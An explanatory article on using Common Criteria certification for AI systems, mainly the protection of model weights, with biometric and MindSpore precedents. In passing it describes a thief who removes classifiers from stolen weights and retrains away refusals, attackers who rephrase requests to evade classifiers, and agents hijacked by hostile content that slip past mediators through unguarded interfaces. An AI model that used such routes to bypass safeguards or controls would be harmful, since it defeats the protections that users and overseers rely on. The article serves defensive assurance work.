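# Applying Common Criteria evaluation to AI systems and the protection of frontier model weights

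## What a Common Criteria evaluation claims, and why it is proposed for AI

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is the international standard for stating and independently checking security claims about IT products. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 18045, sets out the steps an evaluator must follow. Governments use Common Criteria mostly when they buy equipment they cannot take apart themselves, such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. Six governments developed it in 1994 by merging older American, Canadian and European criteria (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria*). The merger spared vendors a separate national evaluation of the same product in every market.

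Certification agencies and laboratories are now considering the same method for AI systems. The easiest way to see what that would involve is to follow an ordinary product through an evaluation first.

### From a threat to a test

The vendor of a remotely managed firewall first writes a security target, a document that states the vendor's claims about this one product. The laboratory will evaluate the product against this document. The vendor also uses it to define a boundary. The part of the product inside the boundary, in a fixed version and configuration, is the target of evaluation. Everything outside is the operational environment, which the evaluation assumes behaves as stated. The boundary doesn't have to cover the whole product as sold. For example, the vendor might include the packet filter and the management interface but leave out a cloud dashboard that most customers use every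 day.

The threats come next. The general model in the Common Criteria Portal's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) defines a threat as an adverse action by some agent on an asset. One threat to the firewall is that somebody on the network reads the administrator's session and learns the filtering rules and passwords. The vendor answers with a security objective in plain language: the firewall shall keep the content of management sessions confidential.

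The vendor then translates the objective into security functional requirements, which state what the product must do. These come from a standard catalogue of eleven classes, including cryptographic support, user authentication and trusted channels. The requirement might be that the firewall accepts management connections only over TLS (the protocol that encrypts web traffic), uses only listed cipher suites (combinations of algorithms), and rejects invalid certificates.

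To test this requirement, the evaluator offers the firewall one cipher suite at a time and records which ones it accepts, then presents a deliberately broken certificate chain and checks that the firewall refuses it for the right reason. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a former evaluator's study of how evaluations fail, describes the kind of mismatch this catches, in which the security target lists twelve cipher suites but the device negotiates nine. Patel draws on experience at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021 and makes no claim about how often each failure happens.

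The vendor has to justify every link in this chain. Each objective must trace back to at least one threat, policy or assumption, and each of those must have at least one objective that addresses it. The vendor must also argue that achieving the objectives would deal with each threat. Dealing with a threat can mean only reducing it, for instance by requiring the attacker to have more expertise.

The chain is weakest at its start, because the standard takes the list of threats as given and the evaluation does not cover how the vendor arrived at it. A laboratory can therefore correctly find that a firewall counters every listed threat even if the list omits the one its buyers worry about most. The vendor also makes assumptions, such as a locked server room and honest administrators. The evaluator may object that these are unrealistic for the type of product, but nobody tests whether they are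 true of any particular customer. If the vendor cannot obtain evidence about a third-party component, even that component goes into the operational environment, with an objective that it works as intended.

### How deep the laboratory looks

The security assurance requirements determine how thoroughly a product is checked against its functional requirements. They state what evidence the vendor must produce and what the evaluator must do with it. The evidence can include design documents, source code, records that link the tested build to a version number, and the manuals that ship with the product.

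The laboratory's evaluators unpack the firewall and follow the vendor's manuals to set it up in the configuration under evaluation. They run the tests, then carry out a vulnerability analysis, in which they look for weaknesses and try to exploit them, up to a stated attack potential (a score for the effort an attack needs). They record the evidence for each verdict in a technical report and send it to the scheme, the national or European body whose rules govern laboratories and certificates. If the scheme's reviewers accept the report, the certificate, the security target and a certification report become public, but the technical report stays confidential.

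There are two ways to decide how much checking a product gets. The older one uses evaluation assurance levels, which are predefined packages of assurance requirements numbered from 1 to 7. A vendor can write its own claims and pick a level for them. For example, Combitech's *Current certifications* lists version 1.0.1 of a Saab information exchange gateway, a product similar to a firewall, at level 4 with an added requirement for fixing flaws and no protection profile. Sun and colleagues explain that a level measures the depth of the checking, so a level 4 product with few security functions may protect a buyer less well than a level 2 product with the right ones. A higher level favours one product over another only when both make the same claims.

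The United States no longer uses the levels. Its scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership, relies on protection profiles, each a reusable set of threats and requirements for a whole category of products. Products must conform exactly, so every certified firewall meets the same profile, with no requirement missing or added. The tests for each requirement are published in advance. American agencies that buy for national security systems must choose from products certified in this way. Buyers can compare these products directly, which the levels never allowed, but they can no longer choose between different depths of evaluation. A vendor also cannot have an unusual protection evaluated if the profile does not cover it, and a product cannot be evaluated this way at all if its category has no profile.

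### What the certificate covers

According to Patel, a certificate means only that an accredited laboratory examined one version of a product, in one configuration, against the requirements in its security target, using the standard methodology, and that a scheme reviewed the work. Public lists of certificates identify products just as specifically. For example, an American entry from June 2026 in sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a searchable database of certificates, names "Juniper Networks Junos OS 24.2R2 for EX4400", which is one release of an operating system on one line of network switches.

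That claim does not cover the next release, features outside the boundary, or the same product with a setting changed. If an administrator enables an old cipher suite for one legacy client, the firewall is no longer in its evaluated configuration, and the certificate no longer applies to it.

A certified product can still have vulnerabilities. Researchers found ROCA, a flaw that let them factor widely used RSA keys, in chips certified at high assurance levels. Others defeated a certified PIN-entry device by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. The evaluators may have followed every step in both cases, because a vulnerability analysis has a budget and an end date that don't bind attackers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page tells buyers not to limit their risk assessment to the certificate.

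### Editions and borders

The standard has changed twice in recent years. The 2022 edition was the first major revision since 2017. It brought exact conformance into the standard itself and added two parts, one on writing tailored evaluation activities and one that collects the predefined packages. It also introduced multi-assurance evaluation, in which the laboratory checks some parts of a product more deeply than others.

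The 2026 edition is a smaller revision. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the new Part 1, appeared in May and replaces its 2022 predecessor. Its foreword lists revised terminology, closer alignment with the evaluation methodology, more accurate rules for combining profile modules, and corrections, none of which concerns AI. ISO/IEC issued the new edition of the methodology, ISO/IEC 18045, in the same month. Evaluators take time to switch editions, and Combitech still names the 2022 text in its 2026 entries.

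Whether a certificate counts abroad depends on the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, an agreement among governments. It had 36 participants by August 2025, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. Some participants issue certificates and the rest only accept them. According to the portal's *Certified Products* page, the arrangement covers evaluations at levels 1 and 2, and those up to level 4 only if they use a collaborative protection profile, which international technical communities write under the arrangement's rules. A level 4 evaluation without such a profile, like that of Saab's gateway, would be recognized under the arrangement only at a lower level.

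Members differ in their enthusiasm for Common Criteria. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019, after its National Cyber Security Centre concluded that evaluating individual products was becoming less important relative to good development practice and quick response to threats, and that few British vendors or buyers asked for it.

In the European Union, a new scheme called EUCC has replaced the national ones. According to FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, the national bodies in the arrangement may not issue new certificates after 27 February 2026, and private certification bodies take over. Because the arrangement expects governments to perform or supervise certification, its management committee had to devise a procedure for private bodies to put the arrangement's mark on European certificates.

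### Model weights, safeguards and the case for certification

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of a fairly standard program and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the program gives useful answers. Nearly all the cost of development goes into producing the weights, which are stored as a file. The running example here is an invented developer whose current checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights, takes up 2 TB. That fits on a portable drive, and a thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. The developer could not recall the stolen copy, and anyone with it and enough hardware could run the model without paying for the training and without the developer seeing what they used it for.

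Safeguards deal with a different problem. They are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as with building a weapon, to people who are entitled to use it. One kind, refusal training, changes the model's weights. Another kind, classifiers, are separate, smaller models that screen inputs and outputs. The invented developer offers its model through a single inference service (the system that runs the model for customers), with a classifier on each side. If a paying customer gets harmful help past both classifiers, the safeguards have failed, but the weights have not been stolen. A thief who takes the weights can run the model without the classifiers and retrain it until it no longer refuses. Weight theft therefore defeats the safeguards too, while a failed safeguard seldom exposes the weights.

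Common Criteria suits the protection of model weights better than it suits the evaluation of a model's behaviour. The standard deals with unauthorised disclosure, modification and loss of use, and the theft of a checkpoint is clearly unauthorised disclosure. A model that gives a harmful answer to an authorised customer has disclosed no file and broken no access rule. The standard allows for other security properties, but ISO/IEC warn that unsuitable methods or irrelevant properties can produce "meaningless evaluation results". Patel attributes the difficulty to the requirements. A claim about cipher suites is a list that a tester can check item by item, but a classifier's behaviour is a learned function with no such list, and its typical failures have to be discovered. It is therefore unclear what a functional requirement for a classifier should assert.

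The case for certification is therefore strongest for the weights. The standard exists for people who must rely on security controls, cannot judge them, and do not want to take the developer's word. A government worried about the theft of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) is in that position. An evaluation would require the developer to name its assets, attackers and assumptions in a public document. An outside laboratory would then check the evidence and attempt attacks, and a certification scheme would review the laboratory's work. With a shared protection profile, developers would have to address the same list of threats. The profile's requirements could correspond to RAND's security levels, which already grade weight protection by class of attacker. Multi-assurance evaluation would let a laboratory spend most of its effort on the module that holds the decryption keys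 and less on the rest of the service. None of this requires understanding what the weights have learned, because the task is to protect a large secret, and laboratories have long experience with products that keep secrets.

People in the Common Criteria community are also interested in evaluating AI. The 2026 programme of its annual conference, ICCC, includes a French proposal for evaluating products that integrate AI, presented by the national cybersecurity agency and a laboratory. Other talks cover an AI protection profile and compliance for systems with large language models.

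One of three concerns about the proposal is that developers will certify narrow configurations. The hypothetical developer could draw the evaluation boundary around its inference service and leave the training cluster, backups and staff accounts in the operational environment. The certificate would be accurate, but it would cover only a part of the company that a thief could bypass.

Another is the slow evaluation cycle, which Patel puts at months to years. The invented developer releases a new model every eight weeks and updates its classifiers every week, so by the end of a six-month evaluation it would have released three newer models and about 26 classifier updates since the version the laboratory was evaluating.

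Another worry is that security engineers will spend their time writing paperwork for evaluators. Even a workshop attached to ICCC is advertised with the remark that certification is "where good products go to slow down". Evaluations also routinely cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Some of these fears are easier to answer than others. Patel attributes badly drawn boundaries and documents written for the wrong purpose to choices that a product team could make differently before it hires a laboratory. The cycle is slow for a different reason, which is that Common Criteria certifies a fixed version. Better preparation by the hypothetical developer would shorten the wait, but the certificate would still cover only that version.

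## Studying the learned components already evaluated

Laboratories have already applied Common Criteria to products that give statistical results and are expected to be wrong sometimes. Fingerprint and face recognisers are the oldest example. A more recent one is MindSpore, Huawei's software framework for building deep learning models, which the Dutch scheme certified in 2022 and again in 2024. Both still needed requirements that a tester could mark as pass or fail.

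### How biometric error rates work

Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so a fingerprint reader stores a template of features when it enrols a user and later scores a new scan's similarity to that template. If the score exceeds a threshold, the reader accepts the person's claim to be that user. The *Biometric Mechanisms Protection Profile (BMPP)* (2021), from BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, puts this decision inside the evaluation boundary, together with the sensor and the comparison software.

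The reader's false accept rate is the share of false identity claims it accepts, and its false reject rate is the share of true claims it rejects. Both rates count whole transactions. If a door allows three tries, an impostor gets three chances in one transaction, so the false accept rate can be higher than the rate of false matches in single comparisons. A stricter threshold lowers the false accept rate but raises the false reject rate. BSI warns that a vendor can easily tune false matches close to zero by allowing more false non-matches, so a low figure for one rate shows little unless the other is also reported. A vendor could also improve both rates by refusing to enrol people whose fingers are hard to read, so testers also report a failure-to-enrol rate.

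These rates describe impostors who use their own fingers. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the sensor something meant to interfere with the system, such as a silicone finger or a mask. A detector for such attacks has its own two error rates, the share of attacks it classifies as genuine and the share of genuine presentations it classifies as attacks.

Testers calculate the first rate separately for each kind of fake. Suppose a laboratory presents 200 gelatine fingers and 200 silicone ones, and the detector passes 30 of the silicone fingers and none of the gelatine ones. The error rate is 15% for silicone and zero for gelatine. A pooled figure of 7.5% would be misleading, because an attacker who learned of the weakness would use only silicone. For phones and similar devices, Biometrics iTC's *SD BIO v1.1*, a guide for evaluating biometric unlocking, also lists an impostor attack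 presentation accept rate. This is the share of fakes that get past the whole device by both fooling the detector and matching the owner's template.

All of these figures depend on whom and what the laboratory tests. A tester can get both kinds of claim from the same volunteers by comparing each person's finger with their own template and with everyone else's. Measuring a very low error rate takes many independent attempts, so a hundred attempts by one volunteer are a poor substitute for attempts by a hundred volunteers. BSI concedes that such tests are expensive and often too small to give the desired confidence. The figures also depend on environmental conditions such as lighting, so a vendor must state the range of conditions in which its product works.

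ISO/IEC 19989, *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020), connects these measurements to Common Criteria. It adds biometric requirements to the Common Criteria catalogue and gives evaluators activities beyond the usual methodology. Part 2 gives detailed recommendations for testing recognition, and Part 3 does the same for presentation attacks. The standard covers only products that use a single biometric characteristic, so it excludes systems that combine face and voice. A revision of Part 1 has reached the committee-draft stage.

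### A fixed list of fake fingers

Germany's BSI had written requirements for detecting fakes a decade earlier, in its *Fingerprint Spoof Detection Protection Profile* (2009). The main requirement is that the product shall be able to detect whether a fingerprint is spoofed or genuine. The vendor specifies what the product does after each result and what further information it passes on.

No detector could meet this requirement literally, because every detector misses some fakes. BSI makes it testable by requiring the detector to be adequate against all the artificial fingers described in a separate document, the Toolbox. The laboratory follows special guidance when it tests the detector against them. Because the Toolbox fixes the attack instruments in advance, the evaluator doesn't need to invent new ones.

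The detector must also return a yes-or-no verdict. BSI does not accept a product that returns only a confidence value for another system to interpret. The product may also send a score to the recogniser behind it, but users must not see that score, because an attacker could use it to improve a fake.

The evaluation uses assurance level 2 without the vulnerability analysis, plus a basic requirement for fixing flaws. BSI states that the evaluation therefore ignores attackers who try different or innovative fakes, and recommends such certificates only where assurance about basic functionality is enough. The 2021 profile has the same gap. It assumes an attacker who uses only the obvious presentation attacks, which are also the ones the evaluators test.

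In the 2021 profile, BSI also declined to adopt the full set of metrics from the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, because it considered metrics unsuitable for this kind of security certification. One reason is that an error rate is an average over many attempts, but an attacker who finds one fake that works can keep using it. A detector that stops 99% of a laboratory's fakes may offer no protection against someone who has found a material that fools it.

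TÜV Informationstechnik (2010), whose staff wrote the 2009 profile, described BSI's stricter twin profile, which includes an entry-level vulnerability assessment. BSI called the twin the preferred choice in general, but several vendors used the purely functional profile. Global Security Mag reported a certificate under it for Morpho's MSO 301 fingerprint reader, and DERMALOG (2020) claimed strict conformance to it for its LF10 kit. *Security Target DERMALOG Fingerprint PAD Kit ZF1/F1* (Tiedemann and Tekampe, 2018) also claims strict conformance to it and leaves enrolment and recognition outside the evaluation, so that kit's certificate covers whether a finger is real but does not cover identity.

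### MindSpore and the class FAI

MindSpore is a library that application developers use to train and run deep learning models. It comes with MindArmour, a second library for attacking models and hardening them against attack. Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) names one threat, the evasion attack, in which somebody alters an image so that a model misclassifies it but a person sees no difference. Huawei claims two functions, both for image classifiers: generating such images and hardening a model against them.

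The evaluation excludes ordinary training and ordinary inference (running a trained model), which Huawei labels "unsecured" use cases. The company adds that the evaluation covers attack and hardening methods in general, not the individual models that developers produce. Huawei also assumes that the training data is trustworthy and that the computing environment keeps attackers from accessing anything stored on the machines. The operational environment would therefore have to protect model weights from theft.

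The standard catalogue has no requirement about a model's accuracy, so Huawei wrote a new class called FAI, for artificial intelligence. Common Criteria permits such extensions. The class has two components:

- FAI_DLA.1 requires the product to implement a named attack on named networks, given a stated amount of knowledge about the model, and to lower the model's accuracy by a stated amount.
- FAI_DLD.1 requires it to implement a named defence and to maintain accuracy according to a stated measure.

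Huawei acknowledges in the class description that attackers may also be after private training data or the confidential model, but neither component covers those aims.

The security target specifies eleven published attacks. Five are white-box attacks, which use the model's parameters, and six are black-box attacks, which use its outputs. Huawei tested them on two image classifiers. LeNet5 classifies handwritten digits with an original accuracy of 98.73%, and the larger ResNet50 sorts small colour photographs into ten categories with an accuracy of 94.93%.

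The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly, in the direction that most increases the model's error. It cut LeNet5's accuracy to 37.66% and ResNet50's to 15.98%. Projected gradient descent, which takes several smaller steps of the same kind, reduced them to 11.52% and 0%.

An attack counts as effective if the accuracy the evaluator measures after it is below *x* + 0.2(1 − *x*), where *x* is the accuracy Huawei measured after the same attack. For the fast gradient method on LeNet5, the threshold is 0.3766 + 0.2 × 0.6234, or about 50.1%. The tolerance can be generous. The Carlini and Wagner attack left ResNet50 with 64.38% accuracy, so it would still count as effective if the network classified 70% of images correctly in the evaluator's test.

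MindArmour hardens a model by retraining it on altered images. To pass this test, the product has to exceed 80% of the accuracy that Huawei measured after hardening, on both altered and original images.

| Network and attack | Altered images, before hardening | Altered images, after hardening (pass mark) | Original images, after hardening (pass mark) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5, fast gradient | 37.66% | 93.51% (74.81%) | 98.35% (78.68%) |
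| ResNet50, fast gradient | 15.98% | 60.41% (48.33%) | 85.62% (68.45%) |
| LeNet5, projected gradient | 11.52% | 93.93% (75.14%) | 97.86% (78.29%) |
| ResNet50, projected gradient | 0.00% | 43.55% (34.84%) | 83.49% (66.79%) |

These requirements fix the network, the images and the attack settings precisely enough that another laboratory could repeat the test and reach the same verdict. But the pass marks come from the product's own results, so a weaker defence would have had lower pass marks. In its change history, Huawei records an update to the black-box test results in November 2023, about five months before the certificate. Nobody derived the marks from what a user would need, and a hardened ResNet50 could pass while misclassifying almost two thirds of the images altered by projected gradient descent.

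Huawei measured each defence only against the kind of attack it had trained the model to resist. It also does not say whether it generated new attack images against the hardened model or reused those that had fooled the original. Reused images would be a much easier test, because a real attacker would target the hardened model.

### Six weeks of testing

SGS Brightsight, a laboratory in Delft, evaluated both versions of MindSpore. Version 1.2 passed at level 2 with an added requirement for flaw reporting (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022, *Certification Report MindSpore 1.2*). Version 1.9 passed at level 4 with the same addition (Brown, 2024, *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9*). The 2022 report classes the product as conformant to the standard catalogue of functional requirements. This looks like a mistake, since Huawei's *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target* (2022) already used the FAI class and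 correctly claimed an extended catalogue.

The evaluators repeated all of Huawei's tests. They also checked whether the images that MindSpore generates fool other AI models. For the penetration test, they used images from other AI frameworks to attack models hardened by MindSpore. This was the most independent part of the work, because the attacks did not come from Huawei's software. The evaluators spent six weeks in total on testing and found no exploitable vulnerabilities.

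That result is hard to interpret. By Huawei's figures, a hardened ResNet50 still misclassifies more than half of the images altered by projected gradient descent, so the verdict cannot mean that hardened models resist evasion. The public reports do not name the other frameworks, and they do not state how often those frameworks' images succeeded or what success rate the laboratory would have counted as a vulnerability. If the laboratory recorded those details, they are in the confidential technical report.

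The testing effort was six weeks for both versions, although the assurance level rose from 2 to 4. Level 4 requires evaluators to examine source code, which level 2 does not, and for version 1.9 they also reused three earlier site audits. The security claims hardly changed, so the higher level does not mean the defence is stronger. The two security targets list accuracies after hardening against projected gradient descent that are identical to four decimal places.

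No protection profile existed for AI frameworks, so Huawei had to define the security problem itself. When version 1.2 passed, the MindSpore project announced that it had worked with SGS Brightsight to set the security objectives, which means the laboratory helped choose the objectives against which it then evaluated the product. The announcement also quotes a laboratory executive who considers the project proof that AI frameworks can be certified. That claim is fair as far as the procedure is concerned, because a scheme accepted a new class of requirements that included accuracy figures, and a laboratory tested them.

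### The distance to a general-purpose model

Both precedents depend on the tester knowing the right answer. A laboratory that has cast a silicone finger knows that it is fake, and every handwritten digit in Huawei's test comes with a label. But a general-purpose model answers open-ended requests. Whether an answer about chemistry is harmful, for example, depends on its details and on what the reader already knows, and two experts may disagree. There are also far too many possible requests to cover with a list like the Toolbox.

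The invented developer's input classifier is a closer match to the fingerprint detector. It blocks a request or lets it through, it has a threshold, and it annoys honest customers when it is too strict. A laboratory could measure both error rates against a fixed collection of known attacks. But new attacks on a classifier take much less effort. An attacker can rephrase a request in seconds, but has to make each new fake finger, and needs a copy of the owner's print to pass as that person. An evaluation that ignores innovative attacks may be acceptable for a door lock with a guard nearby, but for a classifier meant to block help with weapons, it would omit the attackers who matter most.

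MindSpore is further removed, because its certificate covers a developer's tool. If the invented developer had built its model with MindSpore 1.9, the certificate would not cover the model, the 2 TB checkpoint or the inference service. Huawei also runs trained models for customers, but its cloud text-recognition service went through a separate security assessment, according to the MindSpore project.

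The MindSpore case is also a real example of the slow cycle. Huawei began drafting the 1.9 security target in July 2022 and received the certificate 21 months later, in April 2024. The invented developer would have released about eleven models in that time. sec-certs lists the certificate as valid until April 2029, but it applies only to version 1.9.

More recent work in the Common Criteria community is about how to evaluate AI at all. ICCC's 2026 programme includes a talk by KDDI Research, a Japanese laboratory, on evaluating AI-based technology, and a panel on the risks and opportunities of AI cybersecurity evaluation. Judging by their titles, none of the sessions is about a certificate for a general-purpose model.

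## Drawing the boundary of what is evaluated

Huawei left ordinary training and inference out of the MindSpore evaluation, although a developer's weights are exposed during both. Any AI developer that wants a certificate has to decide in a similar way what to have evaluated. The target of evaluation may be a whole product, part of one, several products together, or a technology that may never become a product. The Common Criteria Portal's 2022 text adds the condition that the evaluation of a part should not be misrepresented as an evaluation of the whole. ISO (2025) kept the clauses on boundaries, configurations and environment in the final draft of the new edition.

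### Three boundaries around one system

The hypothetical developer trains its models on a large cluster of AI chips. Every eight weeks, staff copy a new 2 TB checkpoint from the cluster to a weight store, which encrypts it. A separate key service holds the decryption key and releases it only to approved servers.

Those servers run the inference service. A customer's request arrives at a gateway, which checks the customer's account. The request then goes to the input classifier. The serving code (the program that loads the weights and runs the model) adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the customer doesn't see. The model may call a tool, such as a web search, and use the result in its answer. The output classifier screens the answer before the customer gets it.

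The developer could draw the boundary in at least three places.

| | Weight store with key release | Inference service | Whole laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | Encrypted storage, key service, rules for releasing the key, access logs | Gateway, both classifiers, serving code, system prompt, tool connections, decrypted weights in memory | Everything in the other two columns, plus the training cluster, data pipelines, backups, staff accounts and laptops |
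| Assumed about the environment | Nobody copied the checkpoint before it reached the store; approved servers do not leak it; administrators are honest | The weight store works; chips and drivers behave as documented; staff accounts are secure | Outside suppliers of buildings, power and equipment do what they promise |
| Who can supply evidence | The developer's storage engineers and the maker of the key hardware | The developer's serving and safeguard teams; chip and driver makers, if they agree | Almost every department and a long list of suppliers |
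| What an outsider would learn from a certificate | One version of the store releases the key only under stated conditions | One version of the service meets its stated requirements, for instance that every request passes through the input classifier | The developer as a whole protects its weights, if a laboratory could ever finish the work |

The second row matters more here than in an ordinary evaluation. A company that buys a firewall can read the assumption that the server room is locked and make sure that it is. The invented developer runs its own environment, so its customers can't do the same. Each assumption is in effect a promise the developer makes about itself, and the evaluation doesn't test it.

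The weight store is the easiest of the three to evaluate because it resembles products that laboratories already know. The developer could also build it around an already certified hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys. The standard then allows a composite evaluation, in which the laboratory takes the certified module as its base and examines the developer's key-release software on top of it. To do this, the laboratory uses a report that the module's evaluators prepared from their own work.

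This boundary doesn't protect the weights in use, because they must leave the store. Every inference server holds a decrypted copy in memory, so a thief who controls one server can take the weights without attacking the store. The developer can reduce this risk by releasing the decryption key only to servers that prove what software they are running. Servers could do this through remote attestation, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes for a different purpose. The server loads its software into a trusted execution environment, a region of memory that the processor encrypts and isolates even from the operating system. The processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the initial code and configuration that changes if any part of them changes. The key service sends a fresh random number, and the processor returns a signed report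 containing the hash and that number, which stops an attacker from reusing an old report. The key service releases the key if the signature is valid, the number matches, and the hash is on its list of approved software.

Even then, the evaluation would assume that the approved software doesn't leak the weights and that the chip withstands attacks by anyone with physical access to it.

A boundary around the inference service includes the decrypted weights, so it covers more of the attacks a thief would try. It also creates a problem that firewalls do not have because, as Patel points out, customers of an online service have no evaluated configuration of their own to set up. The vendor operates the only copy and keeps changing it. Vendors of more ordinary services have the same difficulty, and the 2026 ICCC programme includes a talk by an Oracle engineer on applying Common Criteria to databases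 sold as a service.

The standard does not rule out the widest boundary. One of its examples of a target is a local network with all its terminals, servers, network equipment and software. In *AI Security Assurance*, Shukla, Wen and Katt (2025) propose a broader target that includes AI models, data pipelines, interfaces and the operational environment, although the Common Criteria definition of a target excludes the environment. They describe their framework as conceptual and still in need of validation. A laboratory that adopted it for the invented developer would have no clear basis for deciding what to leave out of the target.

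### Identifying the version

A certificate applies to one version, so the developer and the laboratory must agree on what counts as a version. For a router, the version is the firmware image. Patel finds that even for routers, some vendors supply a version number that they cannot connect to the image they delivered for testing.

The invented inference service has no single image. Suppose a customer asks the same question on Monday and on Friday and gets a refusal only on Friday. The developer may have replaced the weights, reworded the system prompt, retrained a classifier or moved its threshold, or connected a new tool. It may also have changed the serving code, for example to run the model faster by storing the weights at lower numerical precision. The model's name on the developer's website may have stayed the same. Any of these changes could make the service fail a test it passed before,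 so the version has to identify every component that can change in these ways.

One solution is a manifest, a list with a separate hash for the weights, the system prompt, each classifier and its threshold, each tool connection and the serving code. The manifest should also record settings such as the sampling temperature. A hash of the whole manifest then identifies the version, and evaluators can record that hash with every test result. If the processor measures the manifest at startup, remote attestation can also show that a running server loaded the same version.

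The manifest has gaps that the developer would need to close. The processor measures only what is present at startup, so if the serving code fetches a new system prompt later, the signed report will not show it unless the code checks the prompt against the manifest. A web search returns different pages every day, so they have to count as untrusted input. A hash also shows only that two versions differ. Correcting a comma in the system prompt changes the identifier just as retraining the model does, so someone still has to decide whether the change matters.

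Every configuration that a target's manual allows must meet the requirements. If each customer's system prompt counted as a configuration, the laboratory would have to evaluate an unlimited number of them. The developer would do better to treat these prompts as input from an untrusted user and to claim only requirements that hold whatever the prompt contains.

The weight store avoids most of this. A checkpoint is data that the store protects, like a file on an encrypted drive, so a new model does not change the store's version. The hypothetical inference service would have at least 52 versions a year from classifier updates alone, while the store might keep one version all year.

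Patel recommends that products include a status command that lets an administrator check whether the product is still in its evaluated configuration. The hypothetical developer could do something similar by returning the signed identifier with each answer, so customers could compare it with the one on the certificate.

### Putting the model behind mediators

*Strategies for CC Compliance for Systems with LLMs* (ICCC, 2026) proposes a way for a laboratory to certify a system that contains a language model without evaluating the model. It is the abstract of a talk by Seth Nielson, chief executive of Crimson Vista, listed for 1 October. It assumes that Common Criteria expects a given input to produce a predictable output, which language models don't provide. This overstates the obstacle, since fingerprint scores also vary from scan to scan. The lack of known right answers is a bigger difficulty,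 but the proposal avoids both problems.

Common Criteria uses the term "TOE security functionality" for the hardware, software and firmware in the target of evaluation (TOE) that must work correctly for the functional requirements to hold. A component can be part of the target without belonging to this group, as long as no requirement depends on it. The abstract relies on this distinction to place the language model inside the target but outside the group, isolated from the rest, and leaves enforcement to deterministic programs called mediators.

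Suppose the invented developer gives its model a tool that opens customers' files. The model writes a request for a file. The mediator reads the request, looks up which customer the session belongs to, and checks whether that customer owns the file. It then either opens the file or refuses and logs the attempt. The functional requirement would be that no session can open another customer's file, whatever the model writes. An evaluator can test this without running the model, by sending hostile requests directly to the mediator as if an attacker had taken complete control of the model. The mediator always makes the same decision on the same request, so each test has a clear pass or fail.

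The proposal uses mediators to make evaluation at level 2 possible under the existing rules. At this level, the developer has to explain how its security architecture prevents attackers from bypassing or tampering with the protections, and the laboratory has to carry out a vulnerability analysis. With mediators in place, both tasks concern a fairly small conventional program.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) similarly argues, without using Common Criteria, that mediation still controls any privileged action even if hostile content takes over the model that plans an agent's actions. The paper also proposes pass marks that a laboratory could test, including no leakage between separate areas of memory on labelled tests, a wrongful block rate below 5% on representative tasks, and a median authorisation delay under 50 milliseconds.

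Testing the mediator is not enough. Even if it refuses every unauthorised request it receives, the model may have another way to carry out the same action. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) gives the examples of an unprotected administrative interface, an alternative tool, and a credential that the agent holds independently. Whether every path goes through the mediator depends on how the developer has deployed the whole system. In the invented service, a single forgotten debugging interface could let the model bypass a mediator that had passed all its tests.

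A larger drawback is that the evaluation does not assess the model's behaviour. No requirement depends on the model, so the laboratory has no claim about it to check. If a customer persuades the invented developer's model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the mediator that controls access to the files has no basis for blocking the answer. The model could also delete the wrong file if the customer has permission to delete both that file and the intended one.

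Adding classifiers does not solve this. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for controlling AI agents, places classifiers outside the trusted part of the system along with the language model, because their outputs may be wrong or influenced by an attacker. A mediator could hold every answer until the output classifier decides and keep blocked answers from reaching the customer, but it could not ensure that the classifier blocks the right ones. That limit might be acceptable to a buyer who fears that a manipulated model will open other people's files, but much less so to a government concerned about the model helping with weapons, because the evaluation would not cover the classifier's judgement, on which the safeguard depends.

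Nielson's abstract also describes a longer route, in which protection profiles would gain packages of requirements that define guardrails for probabilistic outputs. The evaluation could cover the model's behaviour again once someone had written requirements that a laboratory could test.

### How boundaries go wrong

Patel's study of failed evaluations covers boundaries that are too broad, too narrow, or so dependent on assumptions that little is left to evaluate. When a boundary is too broad, the vendor has promised design documents and test access for components it doesn't control, and the evaluation stalls while everyone waits for them. The whole-laboratory boundary would have this problem almost immediately, since the invented developer could not supply design documents for its chips' firmware. Patel recommends writing down who will produce the evidence for each component. If no one is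 named for a component, the vendor should move the boundary or get a written commitment before signing the contract.

A boundary that is too narrow leaves out the parts that customers rely on. A developer could, for instance, certify the gateway that checks customers' accounts but exclude the model servers.

The third kind of failure is harder to spot. A vendor may state that a company directory handles user authentication, which makes authentication an assumption instead of a claim that the laboratory tests. Patel accepts that any one such decision may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little to evaluate. The invented weight store, for example, might rely on the company's sign-on system for authentication, a monitoring team for logs, a cloud provider for network isolation, and the inference team to approve servers. All of this is normal engineering practice, but the evaluated product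 would do little more than encrypt files and give the key to anyone the environment approved.

According to Patel, boundary mistakes usually have organisational causes. Marketing staff want to certify as much as possible, or a consultant looks for the smallest claim that will pass, before anyone asks whether the evidence exists. Mistakes found late require extensive rework because the test plans and documents all depend on the boundary. Some corrections are visible in public documents. One Canadian security target records that the vendor expanded the boundary after the certifiers objected. Red Hat removed requirements from the security target for its JBoss application server in one revision and added components in a later one.

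### When a narrow claim is useful

Certifying a weight store has some value even though a thief could go around it. If backups and discarded drives hold only encrypted checkpoints, stealing one is useless without the key, and the certificate shows that an outside laboratory has tried to get that key. With a fixed budget, a laboratory can also examine a small key service much more closely than it could a whole company. Patel raises the possibility of certifying a small, stable core while the software around it keeps changing, but no certification scheme has a workable version of this yet.

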